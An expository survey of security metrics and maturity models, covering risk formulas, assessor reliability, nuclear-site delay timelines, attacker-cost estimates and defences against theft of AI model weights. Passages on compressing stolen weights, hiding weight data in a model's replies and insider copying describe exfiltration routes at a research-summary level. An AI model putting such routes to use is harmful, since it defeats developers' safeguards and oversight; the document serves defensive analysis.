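# Metrics and maturity models for measuring security strength

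## What a security measurement claims and how it can be tested

A security metric is a rule that turns observations of a system into a value meant to represent how secure the system is. The value may be a sum of money, such as what an attacker would have to spend to get in, or a length of time, such as how long defenders take to notice an intruder. A maturity model ranks an organisation's security practices in ordered tiers, by how thorough and established they are. A firm on the lowest tier deals with problems as they come up, while one on the highest follows written procedures and checks that they work. Insurers use both kinds of score to set premiums, and companies ask suppliers for them before sharing data.

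Researchers have never agreed on a definition of "security metric". In *A Survey on Security Metrics*, Pendleton, Garcia-Lebron and Xu (2016) found no widely accepted meaning for the term, and noted that American research bodies had counted the problem among the hardest in the field since 1999. Kunz, Haas and colleagues (2026) still had to supply their own definition in *Developing Security Metrics for Automated Compliance Checking*. They define a metric, roughly, as a reproducible procedure for getting from properties anyone can observe to a value for some aspect of security. Because the procedure must be reproducible, a consultant's overall impression does not qualify, even if it is shrewd.

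Many metrics describe controls, the measures an organisation takes to prevent, detect or limit attacks. Examples include patching (installing fixes for software flaws) and restricting who may open which files. A breach is an attack that succeeds, so a failed attempt to break into a web server is an attack but not a breach.

Model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model, are a hard case for any such score. Producing them can take months and enormous computing power, but they are stored in files that anyone with access and a connection can copy. Whoever copies them can run the model, retrain it for other purposes and remove restrictions that the developer built in. The developer cannot undo the theft in the way that a bank cancels a stolen card or a firm changes a leaked password, because stolen weights run on any suitable hardware without the developer's consent. The theft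 is also hard to notice because the original files stay where they were. The Open Group's *Risk Taxonomy (O-RT)*, a standard from an industry consortium, describes a similar pattern for stolen trade secrets, where the owner loses the secret at once and feels the damage over a long time. RAND, an American research institute, has defined five security levels for weights according to the attackers each should withstand, and a developer that claims one of those levels needs some way to show that it meets it.

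### Strength, exposure and risk

A single score often mixes three quantities. Strength is the money, time or skill an attacker needs to get past the defences. Exposure is how much an organisation offers attackers, who attacks it and how often, regardless of how well it defends itself. Risk is the likelihood and size of future loss.

Suppose a regional chain of dentists and a maker of jet engines have identical defences. Each faces 100 attempts a year by opportunists, who succeed once in a thousand tries. The engine maker also faces five attempts a year by well-funded teams who want its designs, and these succeed one time in five. The dentists should expect 0.1 breaches a year and the engine maker 1.1, eleven times as many. If a breach costs the dentists $100,000 and the engine maker $10 million, their expected yearly losses are $10,000 and $11 million.

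The two firms' defences are equally strong, since any given attacker would have to work equally hard against either. An auditor who judged the defences by the number of breaches would wrongly conclude that one firm's were stronger. Studying only the dentists' records would also teach the auditor nothing about how the same defences fare against a well-funded team.

The arithmetic follows the Open Group, which breaks risk down step by step:

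*breaches per year = attacks per year × probability that the attacker's capability exceeds the strength of the controls*

Risk combines that frequency with the size of the loss. Most losses are small and a few are huge, so size is a distribution, and a single expected figure like the ones above hides much of the variation. For a loss that can happen only once, the standard replaces the yearly frequency with a probability over a stated period. This form suits weights, where the measure would be the chance that a given class of attacker copies them within, say, two years.

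Strength is the hard term in the formula to measure. The Open Group compares it to a rope's weight rating, which stays the same whether the rope holds 10 pounds or 2,000, and which doesn't predict how the rope will fare in a fire. Security has no comparable unit of force, so the standard uses percentiles of attackers instead. A good eight-character password might resist 80% of the people who would try to crack it, but probably fail against a group whose skill is around the 90th percentile. A percentile is less useful than a weight rating because it can change when the password doesn't. If better cracking tools spread, the same password drops to a lower percentile. Percentiles also rank attackers without showing how much they differ in capability. Those differences probably matter most at the top, where a state intelligence service may outspend the next most capable attacker many times over.

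The Open Group warns analysts against dwelling on the worst case, which it says replaces probability with possibility. The advice is sound for an insurer with thousands of clients. It fits model weights less well, because a single theft is enough to do the damage and the most worrying attacker may also be the rarest.

Practitioners do not reliably distinguish these ideas. *Towards a Reconceptualisation of Cyber Risk* (2018) found that their treatment of "cyber risk" is largely inconsistent with the definitions in the literature, and the Open Group itself uses "loss exposure" as another name for risk. Readers therefore need to check what went into an "exposure score" to know what it measures.

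### Inputs, operation and outcomes

Metrics also differ in which stage of security they measure. Input measures record what an organisation puts in, such as money spent and controls adopted. Operational measures record how the controls run from day to day, such as how fast staff install fixes or what share of accounts require a second proof of identity. Outcome measures count breaches and losses. People want to know about outcomes, but these are the rarest events and the worst recorded.

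Pendleton and colleagues sort metrics by cause into vulnerabilities (which include guessable passwords and users who fall for fraudulent emails), defences, threats, and "situations", meaning what happens when particular threats meet particular vulnerabilities and defences. Metrics of vulnerabilities and defences together come close to measuring strength. Threat metrics measure the part of exposure that depends on attackers, and situation metrics mostly measure outcomes. *Measurement Guide for Information Security* (Schroeder, Trinh and Pillitteri, 2024), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, divides metrics in a more managerial way, by whether a control is in place, how well it works, how quickly it works, and what security does for the organisation's finances and mission.

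Both schemes classify the security budget as an outcome, although it is an input. Pendleton and colleagues list security spending as a percentage of the IT budget under situations, and Schroeder and colleagues offer a similar percentage as an example of an impact measure. Classifying the budget as an outcome makes it easy to mistake spending for the security it ought to buy.

The middle of the chain has a larger gap. Pendleton and colleagues drew attacks as arrows striking bars that stood for defences, with thickness showing power, but conceded that existing metrics do not measure that power. They agreed with Pfleeger, an earlier critic, that researchers tend to measure what is easy to measure.

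Schroeder and colleagues explain that the number in a maturity rating such as "level 3" stands for a set of qualities. Level 3 is above level 2, but nobody knows whether the step is as large as the one from 1 to 2, and a firm at level 4 is not twice as secure as a firm at level 2. Schroeder and colleagues decline to call such ratings measurements. They contrast them with a finding that 98% of authorised accounts belong to current employees, which keeps its meaning outside the assessment. That figure can be correct even if an intruder is using one of the other 2% of accounts.

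### How to test a score

Security metrics have been proposed faster than they have been tested. According to Kunz and colleagues, Verendel surveyed 90 quantitative models and argued that their validity remains largely unclear.

Reliability is the easiest property to check. Two assessors score the same organisations separately, and a researcher compares the results. The raw rate of agreement overstates reliability because assessors sometimes agree by chance. Suppose each assessor gives tier 2 to 80% of firms and tier 3 to the rest. By chance alone, they would agree on 68% of firms (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). If they actually agree on 80%, that is 12 percentage points above chance, out of a possible 32. Dividing 12 by 32 gives a Cohen's kappa of about 0.38, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Schroeder and colleagues require that a measure give the same result whoever takes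 it, but this sets a standard without showing that assessors meet it. Agreement also doesn't show that a score is accurate, since two assessors who read the same well-written policies can agree completely about a firm whose staff ignore them.

Predictive validity is the degree to which a score forecasts later breaches. To test it, a researcher records firms' scores, waits, and then compares the breach rates of high and low scorers. Le (2026), in *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments*, calls for this test of maturity models and says researchers should pair them with an independent measure of outcomes. Le argues that a maturity level that correlates with nothing observable describes an organisation's documentation but leaves its capability unknown.

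The test needs many firms. If 2% of well-scored firms and 4% of poorly scored firms are breached in a given year, a study needs about 1,100 firms in each group to tell those rates apart, with the conventional 5% chance of a false alarm and 80% chance of detecting a real difference. Only a handful of companies train the most capable AI models, too few for such a test. Even a score that passed the test would be a weak predictor for any one firm, since 96% of the poorly scored firms would not be breached that year.

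The next difficulty is confounding, since a third factor may drive both the score and the breaches. A firm that holds valuable data will tend to spend more on security and also to attract more attackers, so a naive comparison can make the spending look harmful. Woods and Böhme, in *SoK*, a review of research on quantifying cyber risk, show that in simple statistics more spending or more software updates do go along with more compromises. Once studies account for threat and exposure, indicators of security explain an important part of the differences in compromise rates, especially where a study uses several indicators at once. However, the correction depends on the quality of the data on exposure, and Pendleton and colleagues say that the field has little understanding of how to measure the threats facing an organisation comprehensively. For the same reason, they warn against comparing two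 systems, or one system in two different years, as if the attackers had been the same.

Breach records also omit the breaches that nobody notices. Pendleton and colleagues write *s* = 1 when an attacker has compromised a computer and *o* = 1 when the defender believes so. The detection probability, Pr(*o* = 1 | *s* = 1), is the chance that the defender recognises a real compromise. The number of breaches on record is roughly the true number multiplied by this probability, plus false alarms. If intruders get into each of two firms ten times in a year, and one firm notices eight of the intrusions while the other notices two, the second firm will look four times safer from its record. For the same reason, a firm's record may get worse after it buys better monitoring.

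The error is probably larger for skilled attackers, because they work at staying hidden. One study in the survey looked at attacks that used zero-days, which are flaws the vendor does not yet know about or has not yet fixed. The attacks ran for between 19 and 900 days before the flaw became public, with a median of 240 days. A researcher who followed firms for six months could therefore record many of the victims as having avoided attack.

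Researchers do not learn about every detected breach. *Measuring likelihood in cybersecurity* (2025) describes incidents as under-reported and inconsistently labelled. Le adds that disclosure laws have changed which breaches firms announce and how soon, so counts from before and after a new law come from different samples.

### What each kind of evidence can test

Timed experiments avoid the problem of hidden breaches, because the experimenter knows whether the attack succeeded and when. If a hired team of attackers needs 20 person-days to get in, that time is about as direct a measure of strength as anyone can get, but it applies only to that team. Pendleton and colleagues point out that hired attackers resemble real ones only to a certain extent, and Le observes that scripted attacks show how defences respond to the behaviours the researcher chose. Researchers can use formal models to work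 out what would happen against a wider range of attackers, including richer or more patient ones that nobody has ever recorded. But the results depend on every assumption made about those attackers, and Le identifies a common failure in which the same experts supply a model's parameters and later validate its results.

Operating data, such as logs of when each machine received a fix, are reliable because software can collect them the same way every time. They do not show whether faster fixing prevents breaches. Assessors' judgements can be tested for agreement but little else. Le notes that when a panel of experts agrees that a control works, the finding is only that they agree.

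Incident records show how real attacks unfold and what results from them. They usually leave out firms that were not breached, so they cannot show which practices prevented breaches. That requires a statistical study that follows both breached and unbreached firms and measures their exposure. Such studies are the main test of predictive validity. Random assignment would control for confounding better, and Le holds that only field experiments support causal claims about behaviour. Field experiments suit questions such as whether training helps staff recognise fraudulent emails, but researchers cannot randomly assign foreign intelligence services to targets.

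Any score should therefore be judged on whether it predicts breaches after controlling for exposure, and whether it would still be meaningful against an attacker who rarely or never appears in the data. The first criterion is often enough for an ordinary firm, because next year's attackers will mostly resemble last year's. A developer that has to keep its model weights from a well-resourced state needs to assess both.

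## Timeline models: delay must exceed detection plus response

Security engineers at nuclear sites also have to prepare for attackers who almost never appear in the records. They cannot wait until there are enough thefts to count, so they compare how long a raid would take with when an alarm would sound and how long guards would need to arrive. In *Development of a Statistically Based Access Delay Timeline Methodology*, a report for the American nuclear laboratory Sandia, Rivera, Robinson and colleagues (2013) describe the problem as a race that the attackers win if they finish before the guards can interrupt them. Delay is the time an attacker needs to get past a barrier, and engineers add barriers to give the guards a better chance of interrupting the attack in time.

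### Mapping the routes

The analyst begins with an adversary sequence diagram, which shows every route from outside the site to the target. *Adversary Sequence Diagram (ASD) Model*, Sandia teaching material for the International Training Course, describes a sample site of nested areas separated by layers of protection. Attackers can cross the outermost layer through a gate or over a fence, and the next through a staff entrance, a vehicle entrance or a fenced strip of open ground. Multiplying the choices at every layer gives 72 ways in. A thief also has to get out, and pairing each way in with each way out gives 5,184 routes.

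The analyst then gives each crossing a delay and a chance of detection, both of which depend on the attacker's tools. Explosives open a cinder-block wall quickly but loudly, while hand tools are slower and might go unheard. Software searches for the route with the best odds for the attacker, and the analyst gives the whole site that route's score.

### When delay starts to count

Guards do not set out until they know about a raid. An attacker who has raised no alarm can spend as long as necessary on each barrier, and Rivera and colleagues do not count that time as delay. Suppose the only sensor is inside a vault, the thieves need two minutes to leave once they are in, and the guards need five minutes to arrive. The guards will be three minutes too late whether the vault door takes one hour to drill or ten.

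Engineers call the remedy timely detection: an alarm has to come early enough for the response to succeed. The critical detection point is the last point on the attacker's path where this is still possible. *Vulnerability to Intrusion System Analysis (VISA) Methodology*, a training module from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, gives an example in which guards need 100 seconds to respond. The trainee works backwards from the thieves' escape, adding up the time they need: 10 seconds to get over the fence, 30 to reach it and 10 to leave the building, for a total of 50. Including the 60 seconds they spend freeing the material from its tie-downs brings the total to 110. The guards therefore have enough time if the alarm sounds when the thieves start on the tie-downs, but not if it sounds when they finish.

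A simple calculation counts only the detectors up to and including that point. If there are two, and each independently has a 50% chance of noticing the attackers, the chance that at least one does so is 75% (1 − 0.5 × 0.5). This is the probability of interruption, *P(I)*. The guards must then win the fight, and the chance that they do so once they have arrived is the probability of neutralisation, *P(N)*. The International Training Course's *Evaluation of Physical Protection Systems* (2007) combines them:

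*effectiveness = P(I) × P(N)*

With a 75% chance of interruption and an 80% chance of neutralisation, effectiveness is 60%. Rivera and colleagues point out that a clever attacker will move stealthily up to the critical detection point and then move fast, since an alarm after that comes too late to stop the attack.

### The Oak Ridge raid

In the Oak Ridge module's main example, five attackers with military-style training come at night to steal two containers of highly enriched uranium. An insider has told them about the site's defences. They park a truck beside the fence, and four of them cross on a ladder from the truck's roof, passing over the fence's vibration sensors. They run 60 metres to the building, blow open its door and then the storeroom door, load the containers into backpacks and leave the way they came. The raid takes 155 seconds. Fifteen guards need 140 seconds to reach the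 building after they receive an alarm.

| Step | Original time (s) | Time left afterwards (s) | Time after upgrades (s) | Time left afterwards (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross the fence | 10 | 145 | 10 | 230 |
| Reach and enter the building | 45 | 100 | 70 | 160 |
| Reach and enter the storeroom | 45 | 55 | 45 | 115 |
| Take the containers | 5 | 50 | 65 | 50 |
| Leave the building | 20 | 30 | 20 | 30 |
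| Return over the fence | 30 | 0 | 30 | 0 |
| **Total** | **155** | | **240** | |

The fence sensors will probably miss the ladder, so the first likely alarm comes from the building door. Once the attackers are through it, they need only another 100 seconds, while the guards need 140. Anyone who compared only the totals would still pass the site, because the whole raid lasts 15 seconds longer than the response. The door also has no camera, so the alarm operator would find it hard to tell a raid from a fault.

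Trainees rate each step on detection, on assessment (whether the operator recognises the alarm as genuine), on whether the guards would arrive in time, and on whether they would win. The lowest of these four ratings becomes the step's score, since failure at any stage lets the attackers through. The highest step score becomes the scenario's score, since the guards have to stop the raid only once. Every step of the original raid scores "very low", so the site also scores "very low".

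The upgrades are a second alarmed door behind the first, cameras at the doors and in the storeroom, and restraints that take 30 seconds per container to cut. The raid now takes 240 seconds, and 160 of those remain after the attackers enter the building. The guards need 140 seconds to respond, and the site's rating rises to "very high".

The second door adds 25 seconds to the raid but doesn't add to the 160 seconds the guards have to respond. Oak Ridge counts the time left from the end of each step, and the attackers blow open both doors within the same step. The whole improvement from 100 seconds to 160 comes from the restraints. If the outer door's sensor raised the alarm as soon as that door opened, the inner door's delay would count too, and the guards would have 185 seconds.

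### Adding uncertainty

The top rating depends on a margin of 20 seconds between two times that the trainees treat as exact. Bennett (1977), in *EASI*, had already published a probabilistic method, the Estimate of Adversary Sequence Interruption, which engineers could run on a pocket calculator. They enter a mean and a standard deviation (a measure of spread) for each time, and assume that the times follow a normal, bell-shaped distribution. Bennett and Sasser (1978), in *EASI Program Improvements for HP-67 and TI-59 Calculators*, set out the mathematics. For a single alarm it comes to:

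*P(I) = P(detection) × P(communication) × Φ[(A − R) / √(a² + r²)]*

Here *A* is the mean time the attackers still need when the alarm sounds, *R* is the mean response time, and *a* and *r* are their standard deviations. *P(communication)* is the chance that the message reaches the guards. Φ is the standard normal distribution function, which converts the margin, measured in standard deviations, into the probability that the guards arrive in time. If there are several alarms, the engineer multiplies each alarm's result by the chance that all the earlier ones failed, then adds the products.

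In *Vulnerability Assessment of a Physical Protection System Design*, Ozkutuk and Chirayath cite Sandia tests to put the standard deviation of response times at 30% of the mean. If the attackers' remaining time varies by the same proportion, then at the upgraded Oak Ridge site it has a mean of 160 seconds and a standard deviation of 48, while the guards' response time has a mean of 140 seconds and a standard deviation of 42. The standard deviation of the difference is about 64 seconds, so the 20-second margin is only 0.31 standard deviations, and the guards arrive in time in about 62% of raids. That figure assumes the alarm always reaches the guards. If the sensors detect 90% of raids and 95% of messages get through, the chance of interruption falls to 53%.

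Treating the attackers' remaining steps as independent, as Bennett and Sasser do, lets slow steps partly cancel out quick ones and raises the chance that responders arrive in time from 62% to about 66%. Both figures are well short of "very high", which covers 80% to 100% on Oak Ridge's scale. Under the original assumption, a 90% chance would require the attackers to take about 250 seconds after the alarm.

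In one of Bennett and Sasser's examples, a saboteur needs an average of 10.6 minutes, while the guards need four. A camera outside the building has a 30% chance of detecting the saboteur, sensors on two locked doors have a 97% chance each, and 90% of messages get through. The guards interrupt the attack only 35% of the time. The sensor on the inner door is almost useless because the saboteur is six seconds from the target when it goes off. Increasing the camera's chance of detection to 80% raises the chance of interruption to 75%. Keeping the original camera but halving the response time raises it to 91%.

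The calculation is more precise than its inputs. Rivera and colleagues report that budgets often limit barrier tests to six attempts or fewer, and that mock attackers get faster with practice, although real attackers usually have one chance. Analysts also tend to choose a pessimistic time for every task, so dividing an attack into more tasks can make it look faster. Bennett warned that the method depends on the user identifying the important attack sequences and finding data that fit them. Even so, anyone who doubts the delay for a door can build a copy and time a team breaking through it.

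### From buildings to networks

Winn Schwartau, a security writer, applied the same reasoning to computers under the name "time-based security". A system is secure if:

*protection time > detection time + reaction time*

Protection time is how long the barriers hold. Vault makers can state this time, and safes carry timed ratings, but Schwartau argued that nobody knows the equivalent figure for a network. Complex systems fail unpredictably, administrators misconfigure them, and new flaws appear every day. Schwartau therefore set protection time to zero and measured exposure, which is detection time plus reaction time. In his example, software detects an intrusion in 10 seconds. Notifying someone takes two minutes, getting that person to a place where they can act takes five, and fixing the problem takes another two. The intruder has 9 minutes and 10 seconds of free access, and the owner has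 to estimate how much damage is possible in that time.

If "protection" includes barriers that the intruder passes before anyone could notice, his inequality has the same weakness as a comparison of totals at Oak Ridge. Setting protection to zero avoids this mistake, but then no barrier can improve the score.

Some researchers have tried to give network barriers their own delays. *Cyber/Physical Security Vulnerability Assessment Integration* describes a prototype that MacDonald, Clements and colleagues built at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory. It puts rooms, doors, network zones and logins on one map. A simulated attacker can move between the physical and digital parts, for example by breaking into the server that controls the locks and then walking through the doors. The clock starts at the first detection. The researchers applied the approach to an electrical substation, where an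 attacker could open a switch by hand or by computer.

Joining the two maps is useful because separate assessments of the building and the network would miss attacks that cross between them. The delay estimates are much weaker. In the researchers' illustrative table, two-factor authentication, a firewall on a computer and a system for controlling network access all have the same delays and the same 25% chance of detection. These values are placeholders, and the researchers write that such data exist for physical safeguards but are not widely available for digital ones.

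### Why software barriers may cost so little time

The data may be missing for a deeper reason. Attackers have to cut through a steel door during the raid, however well they have rehearsed, whereas they can do most of the work of breaching a software barrier beforehand. They may spend months finding a flaw and writing a program to exploit it, but they can do this on their own machines, where the defender has no alarms. The finished program may then get through the real barrier in seconds. Those months make the attack more expensive without giving the defender more time to respond. Incident records do include measurements of how quickly intruders moved and how long they went unnoticed, but only for intrusions that somebody eventually discovered.

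Employees with legitimate access are harder still to fit on a timeline. Oak Ridge assumes that non-violent insiders will stop when confronted, so it leaves out arrival time and neutralisation and rates only detection and assessment. In its example, a worker takes uranium from an open storeroom during a break and carries it out with a routine sample. The site's rating rises from "low" to "very high" when it requires two people to be present, installs a gate that needs two badges and has a separate team carry samples. These measures work because somebody notices the theft, not because they delay it. An engineer who copies model weights may raise no alarm if the copying looks like ordinary work, so the developer never starts to respond.

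Insiders can also help outside attackers. When Ozkutuk and Chirayath simulated raids on an imaginary nuclear site, the average chance of interruption along the most vulnerable route was 83%. It fell to 73% when an insider disabled both detection and delay elements on the attackers' path.

Data theft also differs in what a response can recover. Guards can stop thieves at the fence and take the uranium back, so Oak Ridge's timeline runs until the truck leaves. A developer that cuts an intruder's connection protects only the part of the file the intruder has not yet copied.

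### File size as a barrier

The weights of a large model are a very large file, so sending them anywhere takes time, whatever the attacker's skill. This gives defenders a good reply to the claim that software barriers don't delay attackers. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) gives the simplest form of the argument, which is that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than that over the network, by any method.

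The delay is easy to calculate:

*copying time = file size ÷ permitted outbound rate*

Two terabytes is 16 trillion bits, which takes about 4.4 hours to copy at 1 gigabit per second and 18.5 days at 10 megabits per second. These rates can be used to answer Schwartau's question about damage. In 9 minutes and 10 seconds, an intruder could take about 69 gigabytes at the faster rate, or 3.4% of the file, and 0.7 gigabytes at the slower one. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) assumes that part of a model is worth far less than all of it. If so, a response halfway through the copying would still prevent most of the harm.

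In May 2025 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, said it had introduced "preliminary egress bandwidth controls", which limit how fast data can leave the systems that hold its weights. It hopes eventually to make the limits low enough that a thief would find it very hard to finish stealing the weights before being detected, even after compromising much of the rest of the system. The announcement doesn't give a figure for the limit, so outsiders cannot calculate how long a theft would take. Anthropic also said its security measures were aimed primarily at sophisticated non-state attackers, which leaves out the best-resourced states.

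*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for the highest of RAND's five security levels, goes further. It would keep the most sensitive weights in isolated "Weight Enclaves" with a physical limit on outbound bandwidth, meant to prevent theft over the network even if other defences fail. Staff would have to move anything too large for that limit on encrypted drives. The draft's acknowledgements include security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI, who do not necessarily endorse all of it. It is a proposal, and there is no evidence that any developer has adopted it.

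A rate limit must apply to the total data leaving the site. If it applied only to each server, an attacker who controlled 10,000 servers, each allowed 10 megabits per second, could remove two terabytes in 160 seconds. The limit also has to cover every way out, and a network limit does not cover a drive carried out in an employee's bag.

Compression shortens the delay too. Developers usually compress models only as far as they can still run them efficiently, but a thief can accept a copy that needs repair. Brown and colleagues compressed a model with 1.5 billion weights by a factor of about 16, then restored it with a little extra training. Its accuracy on a broad test of knowledge fell by only 1.6%. They think factors of up to 100 are possible, but their evidence for the higher factors is largely how accurately they could reconstruct a bigger model's weights, a less direct test than running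 the restored model. A factor of 16 would cut the 18.5 days to 28 hours, while a factor of 100 would cut them to 4.4 hours and cancel the benefit of the slower connection.

Compression can greatly reduce the chance of detection. Brown and colleagues assume a fixed chance *p* of noticing the theft each day, so a thief who needs *T* days succeeds with probability (1 − *p*)^*T*. If *p* is 10%, the thief has a 14% chance of completing an uncompressed copy and an 89% chance of completing one compressed to a sixteenth of the size. The 10% is only an illustration. A developer would have to find its own figure, which is probably much lower for an attacker skilled at hiding.

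### How low the limit can go

A developer that sells access to its model has to send the model's answers outside its own network. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) note in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* that providers often send hundreds of gigabytes a day. A thief who controls the servers could hide pieces of the weights in that traffic by slightly rewording ordinary replies.

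Rinberg and colleagues, one of whom works at Anthropic, propose checking the replies on a separate, trusted machine. A language model chooses each word or part of a word partly at random, but a computer can reproduce most of those choices if it starts from the same random seed. Choices that it cannot reproduce may carry hidden data. In a test on a model with 30 billion weights, the method limited the thief to hiding data in less than 0.5% of the traffic. For a provider that sends out about a terabyte a day, the researchers estimate that this would lengthen the theft of a one-terabyte model from about a day to more than 200 days. The checking machine has to remain secure, and the method covers only data hidden in replies.

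Another approach is to send less data. In *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, Greenblatt predicted in 2024 that a developer's most powerful model would probably send out, over its whole working life, no more than a few orders of magnitude more data than its own size. He suggested placing copies of a weaker model, whose theft the developer could tolerate, on both sides of the limit. The weaker model can predict much of what the stronger one will write, so the answers can be sent in far fewer bits. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* takes the idea further by having a powerful model send only very short answers to a weaker model, which then writes the full text.

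The time needed to copy a file must still exceed detection time plus response time. If copying takes 18.5 days and responding takes one, the developer has 17.5 days to notice the theft, far more than the seconds available at Oak Ridge. But if nobody notices, the thief gets the whole file. A rate limit can work without an alarm only if the model is out of date by the time copying finishes. For two terabytes to take two years, the total outbound rate would have to stay below about 250 kilobits per second, or 2.7 gigabytes a day. If thieves could compress the file to a sixteenth of its size, the limit would have to be about 16 kilobits per second, slower than most home internet connections in the late 1990s.

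Such a limit would rule out a busy public service unless its traffic could be cut drastically, but it might suit a model that a developer uses only internally. Thiergart and colleagues have in mind this kind of internal use, at a company whose models do much of its AI research. They have not settled whether a developer could still train a model across distant sites if large transfers had to be carried on physical drives.

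A model's size also protects only its weights. RAND warns that the research insights behind a model can leak through conversations or visible screens. Thieves who learn how to build a similar model may not need to copy the original, and a bandwidth limit would barely slow them down.

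## Models of attacker cost and time-to-compromise

The months that attackers spend preparing on their own machines give defenders no extra time to respond, but they do add to the cost of an attack. Researchers have therefore also tried to measure security, as cryptographers have for decades, by what an attack would cost or how long an attacker of a given skill would have to work, whether or not anyone detects the attack.

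### The work of the best known attack

Cryptographers measure a cipher's strength by the amount of work in the best known attack on it, usually expressed in bits. Breaking a cipher with *n* bits of security takes about 2^*n* steps, so each extra bit doubles the work. If the best attack on a cipher with a 74-bit key is to try every key, that means up to about 19 sextillion attempts.

RSA, a common method of encrypting data and signing documents, needs much longer keys because attackers have a faster method than guessing the key. An RSA public key contains a very large number, the product of two secret primes. Anyone who can find those primes by factoring the number can work out the private key. According to *New RSA number factored*, an 862-bit RSA key has a strength of only about 74 bits.

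Researchers check such estimates by factoring practice numbers. Nadia Heninger explained in *New record set for cryptographic challenge* (2020) that cryptographers need regular records to update their advice on key sizes. Her team's 829-bit record, set in 2020, stood until September 2026, when Eric Lu of the AI company Cognition factored an 862-bit number with the help of a coding agent. Sixteen days later, Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored an 896-bit number with Claude and posted the two primes in *RSA-896* (2026), so anyone can check the result by multiplying them.

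Eisele (2026) reports in *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* that Weis's computation took ten days and about 30 GPU-years. A GPU is a processor that does many calculations at once, and completing 30 GPU-years of work in ten days takes about 1,100 GPUs. At an assumed rent of $2 per GPU-hour, the computation would cost about $530,000. But according to Ivezic (2026) in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*, Weis used idle GPUs, so the extra cost was probably much lower. The cost of an attack therefore depends on the resources the attacker already has.

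Both records came from running a known method on GPUs. *Is RSA broken?* (2026), a website that tracks attacks on RSA, attributes them to faster engineering, not new mathematics. It estimates that a 2,048-bit key, the usual minimum today, is about 35 billion times harder to factor than Weis's number. At Weis's rate, factoring one would take about a trillion GPU-years. In November, Google DeepMind's AI agents, working with cryptographers, found cheaper ways to forge signatures and factor keys for the older 1,024-bit size. Kovacs (2026), in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*, reported that keys of 2,048 bits or more remained secure.

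The estimate of a trillion GPU-years is for the best public method, and a better method could make it irrelevant. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that tests of their unreleased models had independently turned up flaws in cryptographic algorithms on which internet security relies. Because the flaws lie in the mathematics itself, the strength figures for those algorithms had been too high from the start, even though nobody had made an arithmetic mistake.

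The companies did not name the algorithms or publish their methods, so outsiders cannot tell which figures to lower or by how much. They said the findings were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the American post-quantum standards, which are meant to resist quantum computers. They also moved up their own switch to those standards from several years away to the first half of 2027.

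A published strength figure is an upper limit on the effort an attack requires, and the actual effort may be far lower. This matters most for state attackers, since an intelligence service that found a weakness would have good reason to keep it secret. A developer that encrypts its model weights cannot rule out an undisclosed weakness by citing the length of its keys.

Upper limits on the cost of an attack are easy to verify when the attack takes little enough computation to run. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and a better attack on a reduced version of AES, the most widely used block cipher. Neither affected any system in use. *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) explains that the HAWK attack runs in a few hours against a weaker version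 of the scheme, so anyone can run the code and see whether it recovers keys. The AES result is harder to check because the improved attack still takes too many steps to carry out. A computer can check a formal proof that the attack takes fewer steps than before, but an expert still has to check that the theorem describes the right problem.

### Cost to break

Most software has no equivalent of the factoring records used to estimate the strength of cryptographic keys. In *Quantitatively Differentiating System Security*, Schechter (2002) proposed using prices instead. He defined a system's cost to break as the lowest expected cost to anyone of finding and exploiting a vulnerability in it. A system that costs at least $1,000 to break is strong enough to protect $100 from a thief who wants a profit, provided the thief cannot use the same attack ten or more times.

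Schechter's method uses rewards to set limits on the cost of breaking a product. To show that a rival's product is weak, a company offers a reward for the first working exploit, a program or technique that takes advantage of a flaw. If someone sells it one for $20,000, a criminal could have bought the same exploit for that price, so the rival's product costs at most $20,000 to break. A trusted third party would confirm the purchase so that the company need not show its rival the flaw. To set a lower limit for its own product, the company offers a reward for every new flaw and fixes each one. Once the reports stop, it can claim that breaking the product costs at least as much as the reward.

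With a fixed reward, a company may pay $50,000 for a flaw that someone would have found for $5,000. Schechter suggested starting low and raising the reward over time. Suppose one tester can find a flaw for $5,000 and the next cheapest can do so for $8,000. The first tester would like to wait for a bigger reward but risks losing it to the second once it passes $8,000. The flaw should therefore sell for between $5,000 and $8,000. After the company fixes it, the reward starts rising again, and the next sale gives a new estimate of the cost of finding a flaw.

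A sale gives a sounder upper limit on the cost of an exploit than an unclaimed reward gives for the lower limit. The sale proves that somebody had an exploit and was willing to sell it at that price. A reward may go unclaimed because nobody could find a flaw for that amount, or because the people who could had better offers or an employer that forbade them to sell. Schechter thought that RSA's makers had set a "reassuring lower bound" on its strength by offering up to $200,000 for breaking its keys, but an intelligence service with a secret method would have been very unlikely to reveal it for that sum.

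### What exploit prices cover

Some buyers publish prices. In 2024 Crowdfense, a company that buys exploits and resells them, mainly to governments, advertised $5 million to $7 million for a way to break into an iPhone and up to $3 million for a way to break into the Chrome browser. In October 2025 Apple, which pays for reports of flaws so it can fix them, raised its top reward to $2 million, and bonuses could raise a payment above $5 million.

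These are offers, usually the maximum for an exploit that works reliably without the victim's help. Most sellers will get less, and only a completed sale would set an upper limit on the cost to break. Apple's reward cannot set a lower limit either while a broker offers more, because Schechter's argument requires the developer to outbid everyone else. Prices also depend on demand. An exploit for a popular phone is expensive partly because many agencies want one, while a flaw in an obscure storage server might sell for little even if it took just as long to find.

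An exploit is only one of the expenses of stealing model weights. The attacker may also have to get the exploit to the right employee's device, move from there to the servers that hold the weights, get past the access controls and copy the file unnoticed. If three of those steps each needed a $5 million exploit, the total would be $15 million plus labour. But cost to break is the price of the cheapest route, so if an employee would copy the file for $500,000, the cost to break is at most $500,000, however much the exploits cost. Published exploit prices don't cover bribery, stolen passwords or badly configured servers.

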